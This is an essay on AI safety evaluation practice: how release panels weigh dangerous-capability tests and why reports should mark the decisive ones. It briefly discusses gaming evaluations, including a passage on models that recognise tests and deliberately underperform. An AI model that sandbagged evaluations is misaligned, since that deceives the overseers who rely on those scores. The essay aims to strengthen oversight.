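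Part of the disagreement may come from the statistical models. Earlier studies assumed that everyone weighs every attribute, but only 40% of participants in the new studies did. The rest took shortcuts, such as considering a single attribute. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes a test of self-insight as a comparison of two models of the same judge, one inferred from decisions and one from the judge's own description. If the two differ, the inferred model may be the wrong one.

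The newer studies also gave people favourable conditions for explaining their choices. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to notice how they chose, and the participants made 100 similar choices before describing their method. A safety panel, by contrast, considers one model at a time, often over weeks, using evidence that ranges from benchmark scores to interviews. Nisbett and Wilson expected accuracy to fall with time, as people forget what they saw and fill the gaps with plausible reasons. A panel member's account is useful evidence about which evaluation was decisive, but it can easily be wrong, especially months later.

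Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests a way to check panel members' accounts of how they weighted the evaluations. A developer could ask an expert who was not on the panel to guess the weights. If the guesses were as accurate as the members' own accounts, those accounts would add little to what any expert already knew.

### Eight releases and twelve evaluations

Outsiders usually have too few decisions to infer how a developer weights its evaluations. Suppose a developer has published twelve evaluation results and an overall risk rating for each of eight models. If each rating is modelled as a weighted sum of the results plus a constant, there are 13 unknowns but only eight equations. Unless one model's results are an exact mixture of the others', infinitely many sets of weights will reproduce all eight ratings exactly.

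A smaller example shows why this matters. Two past models have scores for danger on three evaluations, and the panel has rated the overall risk of each:

| Model | A | B | C | Panel's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Second | 50 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| New | 80 | 30 | 40 | ? |

The panel may have considered only B, averaged A and C, or averaged all three. Each explanation fits both past ratings exactly, but they predict different ratings for the new model: 30, 60 and 50 respectively. If the developer blocks any model rated above 55, it would block this one only if the second explanation is right. We cannot tell from the past ratings whether B was the only evaluation that mattered or had no influence.

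Yes-or-no verdicts contain even less information. If the panel judged all eight models to be below a capability threshold, a panel that ignored every evaluation could have produced the same record.

With twelve evaluations, it would take at least 14 releases before the record could be inconsistent with every possible set of weights, and many more to estimate the weights reliably. By then, the developer would probably have changed its tests, as OpenAI did when it replaced two of its three Critical biology tests.

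Even a long record of an expert's judgements may not reveal the weights behind them. Waller showed in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that an equation with three or more cues has infinitely many alternative sets of weights that all fit equally well, and that their fit can be very close to the best possible. UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* gives an example in which the alternative weights explain only half a percentage point less of the variance than the best ones.

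The problem is worse when evaluations are correlated. Suppose all scores are standardized, two virology benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9, and the best-fitting weight for each is 0.40. Changing the weights to 0.56 and 0.24 would reduce the variance explained by only half a percentage point. The first benchmark would seem to count for more than twice as much as the second, even though both sets of weights fit the data almost equally well.

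Different measures of importance also tend to disagree when cues are correlated. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the judgement for each unit of change in a cue. This weight is close to what a reader wants to know about a decisive evaluation, though a change in the rating affects the decision only if it moves the rating across the threshold.

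Unpublished evidence can mislead outsiders too. If a panel relied on a confidential red-teaming exercise whose findings usually agreed with a published benchmark, an outsider using a regression of its decisions on published scores would attribute the exercise's influence to the benchmark.

The developer could do better by putting hypothetical cases to the panel, as Slovic did with the brokers. For twelve evaluations with two levels each, as few as 16 well-chosen cases would separate the weights, if the panel judged fairly consistently and interpreted each evaluation independently of the others. Slovic's findings suggest that experts do interpret results in combination, so something closer to his 128 cases would be safer. Those took each broker nine or ten hours, which is a reasonable amount of time for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model. The main weakness is that people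 may judge an imaginary model differently from a real one with a launch date.

The panel could also record its weights before it sees any results. Nobody would then have to infer or remember them, but the panel might not follow them. Slovic and colleagues report that even people who know the correct rule have trouble applying it consistently. Comparing the recorded weights with the panel's answers to hypothetical cases would show whether the panel was applying them consistently.

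### When a committee votes

Suppose that three advisers know exactly what they think and why. They agree that a model is safe to release only if two premises are true: its scores are too low for it to help an attacker, and the testers drew out its full abilities. They vote as follows:

| Adviser | Scores are low enough | Testing drew out full abilities | Safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
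| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The advisers accept each premise by two votes to one, but only one of them accepts the conclusion. The group therefore releases the model if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. Every adviser has been consistent, and the evidence is the same in both cases.

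The voting method also determines which new evidence could change the decision. Under the premise vote, one adviser's loss of confidence in the testing could block the model. Under the conclusion vote, the model is already blocked, so further doubts change nothing. Better evidence of thorough testing, however, could persuade the second adviser and reverse the verdict. Someone looking for the decisive evaluation would therefore need to know which voting method the group used as well as what each adviser believed.

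This can happen often. Suppose each adviser has an 80% chance of accepting each premise, independently of the others. The two methods then disagree about 10% of the time with two premises, and about 32% of the time with nine, the number of claims that the cyber safety case template requires.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. They proved in 2002 that a group cannot guarantee consistent conclusions if its voting rule allows every consistent combination of individual views, counts all members equally and treats every proposition in the same way. Voting on the premises, for example, gives up the last condition because it treats the premises differently from the conclusion.

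Premise voting makes the verdict easier to explain, because the group accepts the reasons from which it follows. A group that votes on the conclusion may have to report that it accepts both premises but rejects what they imply. Premise voting was the riskier method here, but it is not always. If the advisers were voting on whether the model was dangerous, and danger required two premises to be true, the same pattern of votes would block the model under premise voting and release it under conclusion voting.

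### Changing the weights after the results

A panel sometimes gives a test less weight after seeing its result. This can be an honest correction. If testers discover that a grading program marked wrong answers as correct, the panel should discount the score, whatever it had planned. But a panel can also discount a test to reach the verdict the company wants, since almost every evaluation has some flaw that could justify ignoring it.

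People can do this without realising it. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students insisted that the irritating qualities had made them dislike him, when their dislike had in fact caused the irritation. A panel that has come to trust a model might similarly judge a test with alarming results to be weak, then sincerely cite that weakness as a reason for trusting the model.

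Unequal scrutiny can distort a verdict even if every flaw the panel finds is real. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones. The panel re-examines the test only after it flags a model, and half the time, whether or not the model is dangerous, the panel finds a flaw that seems serious enough to dismiss the result. These dismissals cut the false-alarm rate to 2.5% but raise the share of dangerous models missed to 60%. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was one-sided in the same way.

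A reader needs to know when the panel learned of a test's flaw to judge whether discounting the result was a correction or a convenient excuse. Anthropic discounted the manipulation result for Mythos 5.1 partly because the test used simulated people. That limitation didn't depend on the model's score, so a note written before the test that called it weak evidence for this reason would strongly support Anthropic's decision. Anthropic's other reason was saturation, which may become apparent only after a model scores highly, so an earlier note about it would be less likely to exist.

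A dated note is more reliable than memory. Slovic and colleagues describe research in which people recalled their earlier predictions about events. When an event had happened, they tended to remember having considered it more likely than they really had. Panel members could make the same mistake about their doubts and believe that they had always distrusted a test.

The record should also show whether the panel looked for the same flaw in tests with reassuring results, and whether the person who judged the flaw serious already knew the score. The direction of the changes also matters. OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in its biology tests made GPT-6 Astra look more capable, which is hard to explain as an attempt to get a lower rating. A long run of changes that make a model look safer is suspicious, though a single one proves little. If honest corrections were equally likely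 to go either way, ten in a row would favour release about once in 1,000 times.

Finally, the panel can record the verdict it would have reached with the original weights. If that differs from the actual verdict, reweighting the test changed the outcome, and the people approving the release should examine the decision to reweight as carefully as any evaluation.

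## Whether reports should mark the decisive evaluations

A panel's private notes on how it weighed the evidence can help the executives who approve a release, but outsiders benefit only if the developer publishes something similar. The most specific proposal for what to publish is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. The team, which includes people who work at METR, SecureBio and GovAI, revised the standard after feedback from 23 outside experts, including people at AI companies.

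### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria. A model report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Most of the criteria concern how testers built and ran an evaluation, such as the number of questions and the graders' qualifications. Three deal with how the results support a verdict:

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What a score can show | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, or a statement that the evaluation is "not core to the safety assessment" | Score ranges that would rule the capability in or out, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
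| How the evidence supports the conclusion | The conclusion and its effect on the developer's decisions | How much specific evaluations contributed, and any other important evidence |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Results or other evidence that could have changed it significantly | Whether the developer registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party |

A developer gets full credit on the first criterion just by stating that an evaluation is not core to its assessment. It has to give score ranges only for the other evaluations.

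McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with passages from imaginary reports. In one, a model takes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill and leads to further testing, so the test can be decisive only if the model does badly.

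Another passage ranks the evidence for a rating of medium risk. An uplift study with novices is "primary" evidence, red-teaming is "important", a multiple-choice benchmark is "supporting" and a consultation with six government experts is "minor". A further passage gives the conditions for a higher rating, which requires at least three of the following:

- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
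- It raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests find a major increase in the threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards.

The labels fit poorly with this rule. The uplift study is labelled "primary" and the expert consultation "minor", but the rule counts an uplift result as much as an expert panel's opinion. If the model meets two of the conditions, meeting any one of the other three would raise its rating. Readers can therefore tell which results could have changed the verdict more easily from the rule than from the labels. STREAM lets a developer that uses a rule such as "three out of five" state it instead of describing how much each evaluation contributed.

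STREAM covers benchmarks but not uplift studies or red-teaming, although McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to matter for those too. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer that explains exactly how it reached a poor conclusion could still get full marks.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made the first comparison with the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before STREAM. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, which leaves 23. Of these, 16 were each met at least partly by one or more reports, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven, including the criterion on what would have changed the conclusion.

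These totals combine the best parts of three reports. The best-documented evaluation in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues chose companies with comparatively detailed reports, so the industry average was probably lower.

All three graders had also helped write STREAM. For most evaluations, two of them graded independently before the group discussed their disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They still thought reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades.

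The missing criterion comes closest to marking decisive evaluations. Reed and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks and that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, but neither company had explained which combination of results would have led to a different rating. Reed and colleagues considered it especially important to know what would have led to a higher rating.

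The 2026 reports would probably do better. OpenAI lists informational assessments of GPT-6.2 under a separate heading, which does for a group of tests what STREAM asks reports to do for each test. The thresholds for GPT-6 Astra's eight biology tests should earn credit for score ranges. OpenAI also says that further laboratory studies might change GPT-6 Astra's High rating. This arguably meets the minimum for the criterion that no report met in 2025, though it covers only evidence that could lower the rating, not raise it.

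### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

Other proposals would tell readers more about each evaluation, but not how much it counted in the release decision. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that reports describe who carried out an evaluation, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They graded 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these six subjects and on three general principles: justifying choices, stating assumptions and acknowledging limitations. The average score was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. Reports scored highest on acknowledging limitations, at 1.30, and lowest on how evaluators were chosen and paid, at 0.15.

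Information about evaluators' incentives is most useful for decisive evaluations. If a verdict depends on a single red-teaming exercise, it matters whether the red-teamers were hoping for more work from the developer. Their incentives matter much less if the exercise could not have changed the verdict.

Marking only tests would also leave out the assumptions behind them. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify these assumptions in any safety plan or regulatory process. The 2025 sabotage report shows why this is necessary, since doubt about training pressure weakened Anthropic's argument without changing any scores.

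*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes an online system that automatically gathers published results, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It shows readers whether a report gives the settings needed to rerun a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It does not show how much weight a result had in a decision, and it could not extract that from reports that leave it out. Ghosh and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. This is a practical problem for any labelling scheme, but it would be a smaller one if developers had to label only the main evidence for their verdicts.

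Their data also show how little readers can usually check. At least one of a few basic settings was missing for 96.5% of the results. Only one party had reported scores for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. A difference of that size could change a verdict when a score is close to its threshold, so someone else should also run any decisive benchmark.

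The system also has a field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that researchers file before running a study. This field was empty throughout the public results, though evaluators may have recorded such plans elsewhere.

### Legal duties and company advice

In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report must contain "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, and describe both the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold and how the developer decided to proceed.

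The clause on conditions comes close to STREAM's criterion on what would have changed the conclusion. But a developer could satisfy the clause by describing future events, such as someone finding a better way to draw out a model's abilities, without identifying an existing test whose result could have changed the decision. The public may also see much less than the AI Office does. The Code asks developers to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it lets them remove sensitive information.

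California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, "the results of those assessments" and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer's safety framework must also explain how it uses assessments in deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer could meet these requirements by summarising fifty evaluations with equal emphasis.

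Neither the Code nor SB 53 therefore requires a developer to name its decisive tests. SB 53 might discourage it from doing so. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers may prefer a vague account of the evidence to a label that could turn out to be wrong. But the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which should protect an honest mistake.

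Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends how to design, run and report tests of whether a model's behaviour causes or contributes to harm, as distinct from tests of dangerous capabilities, such as those for CB-2. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of evaluations that someone built, and adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". This is a good reason to tell readers which evaluation is behind a claim, but one company's advice does not oblige anyone to do so.

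### Key studies in chemical registration

REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, already uses a label for the most important evidence. Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. For each property, such as toxicity or skin irritation, a company can submit many studies and labels each one by its role, for example as a key study, a supporting study, part of the weight of evidence, or a study disregarded because of serious flaws. The agency's guidance defines a key study as the one most suitable for describing the property, based on its quality, completeness and representativeness.

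If several studies address the same effect, the company must normally use the one that raises the most concern to calculate a safe level of exposure. Suppose three rat studies found no harm at daily doses up to 10, 30 and 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The company would normally start from 10. If it started from 30 instead, perhaps because the first study had used contaminated feed, it would have to justify the choice fully and document both studies.

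A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to hide an alarming result among the informational ones. It would require, for instance, the explanation Anthropic gave for discounting the manipulation test on which Mythos 5.1 scored in a worrying range. Developers would have to give such explanations only for results more alarming than the ones they relied on, so the rule would add little work.

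REACH also shows that labels don't ensure good evidence. The agency found so many registrations with missing information that in 2020 the EU raised the minimum share it must check from 5% to 20%. Most of the chemical companies' studies also follow internationally agreed methods, an advantage that AI developers lack. Deciding which of three rat studies is the most alarming is easier than comparing a red-teaming exercise with a test of protein mutations.

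### Declared outcomes in medical trials

Medical researchers go further and name the decisive outcomes in advance. A clinical trial may measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, but researchers now register one or a few of these as primary outcomes and judge the treatment mainly by them.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trial results from before and after researchers began routinely registering their primary outcomes on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

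Twelve of the later trials found significant benefits on other cardiovascular outcomes. Without a declared primary outcome, the researchers could have presented some of those benefits as the main result. This supports the view that earlier researchers sometimes chose their main outcome after seeing the data.

The comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the change. Other reporting standards improved over the same period, and better routine care may have made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. But Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo had not changed, and industry sponsorship was unrelated to the results. The fall from 57% to 8% is also very large, so registration probably explains at least part of it.

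AI developers can choose in a similar way, but their incentive is to find no danger. Suppose that ten independent tests each miss 20% of dangerous models. If a developer names one decisive test in advance, it has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If it waits for the results and then gives most weight to whichever test is reassuring, the chance rises to 89%. A rule that treats a model as dangerous only if all ten tests flag it would have the same error rate, although the developer may sincerely believe that it relied on one good test.

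Registration makes this kind of switch visible but doesn't prevent it. In the COMPare project, researchers led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. They found discrepancies in 58, including outcomes dropped or added without explanation. The plans were public, so anyone could have found these discrepancies, but few people had looked.

A label written after the verdict shows readers where to look for mistakes, but one written before the test can also show whether the developer changed its mind when it saw the score. Developers who did not want to publish the label immediately could file it with a government institute. STREAM allows this, and it lets developers revise their interpretation later as long as they acknowledge the change.

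### What marking would improve

Marking the decisive evaluations would help reviewers use their time well. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for a report with 50 evaluations, of which five are decisive. Dividing the time equally gives each evaluation 48 minutes. A reviewer who knew which five were decisive could spend eight hours on each. If each hour of work on an evaluation has a 20% chance of uncovering a serious flaw, the chance of finding one in a given decisive evaluation rises from 16% to 83%.

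METR's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests this benefit is real. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had made clear that its verdict on automated research rested mainly on the staff survey. METR could therefore examine the survey closely and find the missing answer. A reviewer who divided the same effort among dozens of saturated benchmarks might have missed it.

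Marking the decisive evaluations would also make it easier for people without special access to notice errors. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no more capable. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version that it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. Virologists would have had good reason to question the format before relying on the tie if OpenAI had marked the test as decisive, and could have spent their time on something else if it had marked the test as informational.

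A label marking a test as decisive would work only if it identified the exact version of the test. Otherwise a developer could make the test easier or harder from one model to the next while keeping the same name on its list of decisive tests.

Marking the decisive tests would also expose changes in a developer's standards. Developers already disclose some of these changes. For example, the August 2026 risk report has separate sections on Anthropic's updated thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days. But a developer can change which tests count without changing a threshold or the text of its framework. If reports on successive models marked their decisive tests, readers could see when a test that was decisive for one model became informational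 for the next. They would then know to look for an explanation, and there may be a good one, such as saturation.

### Training to the marked test

Developers might train their models to do well on whichever tests they have to mark as decisive. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. On tests of dangerous capabilities, doing well usually means scoring low, so a developer could, for example, train a model to forget the material in one virology test while leaving the rest of its knowledge of virology intact.

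Marking the decisive evaluations in a report puts more pressure on the developer to score well on them. Once journalists and regulators know that a test is decisive, a bad score on it does the developer more harm, and even an honest team may find reasons to rerun the test. The label gives the developer no new information, because the developer already knows which tests its verdict depends on, and a dishonest one could game them whether or not the report marks them.

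A score can be distorted without deliberate cheating. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested several variants of a model to get good results on a particular benchmark. If a company gives five equally capable variants a test with a standard error of 3 points, the lowest score will on average be about 3.5 points below their true ability, which could be enough to bring a model under a threshold.

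The best protection is a held-out version, a second set of questions that the developer never sees. Suppose a model scores 30% on 200 published questions and 45% on 200 equally difficult held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Retesting the chosen variant on new questions also removes the advantage of having picked the lowest of five scores. An outside organisation would have to keep the questions and replace them regularly, since each round of testing could reveal something about them.

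Held-out questions would not catch a model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms, because it would underperform on both versions. This is a serious problem for evaluations in general, but marking the decisive evaluations does not create it. The objection therefore applies mainly to naming a fixed public test that every developer must use for years, and much less to requiring each developer to disclose which tests it relied on for a particular model.

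### Neglect of the unmarked tests

If a report marks five evaluations out of fifty, many readers will look only at those five. They might miss an early sign of a new danger in an exploratory test that has no threshold yet. They might also accept the developer's view of what matters. A company could mark the tests its model passed comfortably and label the embarrassing ones informational.

Readers skip most of a report that is more than 200 pages long. Without labels, they choose what to read by where it appears, how large the numbers are, or whether the company's announcement mentions it. Labels marking the evaluations that the release decision depended on would usually be a better guide, even if the company wrote them.

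The REACH rule for key studies deals with much of the remaining problem. If an unmarked result were more alarming than the marked ones, the developer would have to explain why it did not rely on that result, so it could not dismiss a bad score by calling it informational. Reviewers could also check a few unmarked evaluations at random. If the developer had mislabelled nine of the 45 informational evaluations, reviewers who checked five would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the nine.

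The remaining objection is that the marked tests may not cover every danger. For example, a list of tests would have left out the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk. A report should therefore mark decisive evidence of every kind, including incidents and earlier verdicts. If it does, this objection is a reason to keep publishing the other results, but not to leave the decisive ones unmarked.

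### False precision

Marking an evaluation as decisive can make a judgement look more exact than it was. If experts reached a verdict by weighing all the evidence together, they might pick one evaluation only because they were asked to.

Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons for a holistic approach. They recommend that a developer publish an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk than it expects. The set "need not be a pre-commitment", and the developer can revise it when it learns something new. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, the developer might say that alarms on any two of the four Critical biology tests would probably have led to a higher rating, unless experts had found a flaw in one of them. Readers would then know roughly what mattered without thinking the company had followed a formula.

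The labels need more than two values. If several alarms would each have been enough to produce the verdict, a developer could mark them as jointly decisive, since calling them informational would be misleading. It could also mark an evaluation as unclear if the developer's experts disagreed about how much it mattered. Under a separate STREAM criterion, reports should describe notable disagreements about how to interpret results.

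Scores near a threshold pose a similar difficulty. If a 6-point change in a score is plausible, a developer could argue at length about whether an 8-point change is too, so publishing the margin would often be simpler. For example, the developer could write, "The rating would have changed at 60%, and the model scored 53%, with a standard error of 3 points." Readers could then judge whether a large enough change was plausible.

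These remedies work less well for a verdict that the developer reached without any thresholds. If nobody consulted an indicative set during the decision, the set only records what the experts think they would have done, and they can be wrong about that. This is the strongest remaining objection, and it is a reason to write the indicative set before the results come in, when the experts can still use it and can explain any verdict that differs from it. For a verdict already reached holistically, the accurate label may be "we cannot tell which evaluation decided this". That label would be worth publishing too, so that readers don't assume a reassuring score in the report was the reason for the verdict.

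### Security and commercial secrets

Some details of an evaluation could help an attacker. A test of weapons knowledge may contain the knowledge it tests for, and an attacker could follow a description of how red-teamers got past a safeguard. Other details could help competitors, such as how much computing power a company uses and for what.

Most labels reveal none of this. A developer can disclose that a private red-teaming exercise was decisive, and that a median rating of 3 instead of 2 would have changed the verdict, without publishing any prompts. But if a report explains that a model stays below a threshold only because it cannot do one step of an attack, attackers learn which step they need other help with. Anthropic still published the four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, evidently because it thought a general description was safe.

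McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer shows the details to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that organisation's statement in the report. The statement could confirm that an omitted result was decisive, that the developer set the threshold before the test, and that the score fell on the side of the threshold the developer claimed.

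Developers have begun to give outsiders the access this would require. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR started receiving access similar to an employee's in October. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It gives these evaluators information it considers too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and wants them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

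An attestation's value is limited by the evaluator's access and independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, under older terms, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reader who sees only the reviews a company allowed cannot know whether it blocked others. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

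*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes wider doubts about whether the science of evaluation is good enough and evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. Reports should also disclose who paid for the work and what the company could remove. Staufer and colleagues found the least information on this subject.

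There are still good reasons to keep the content of some tests secret, and sometimes the size of a result. But even in METR's heavily redacted November study, Anthropic could have let METR mark which undisclosed kinds of evidence would have changed the verdict.
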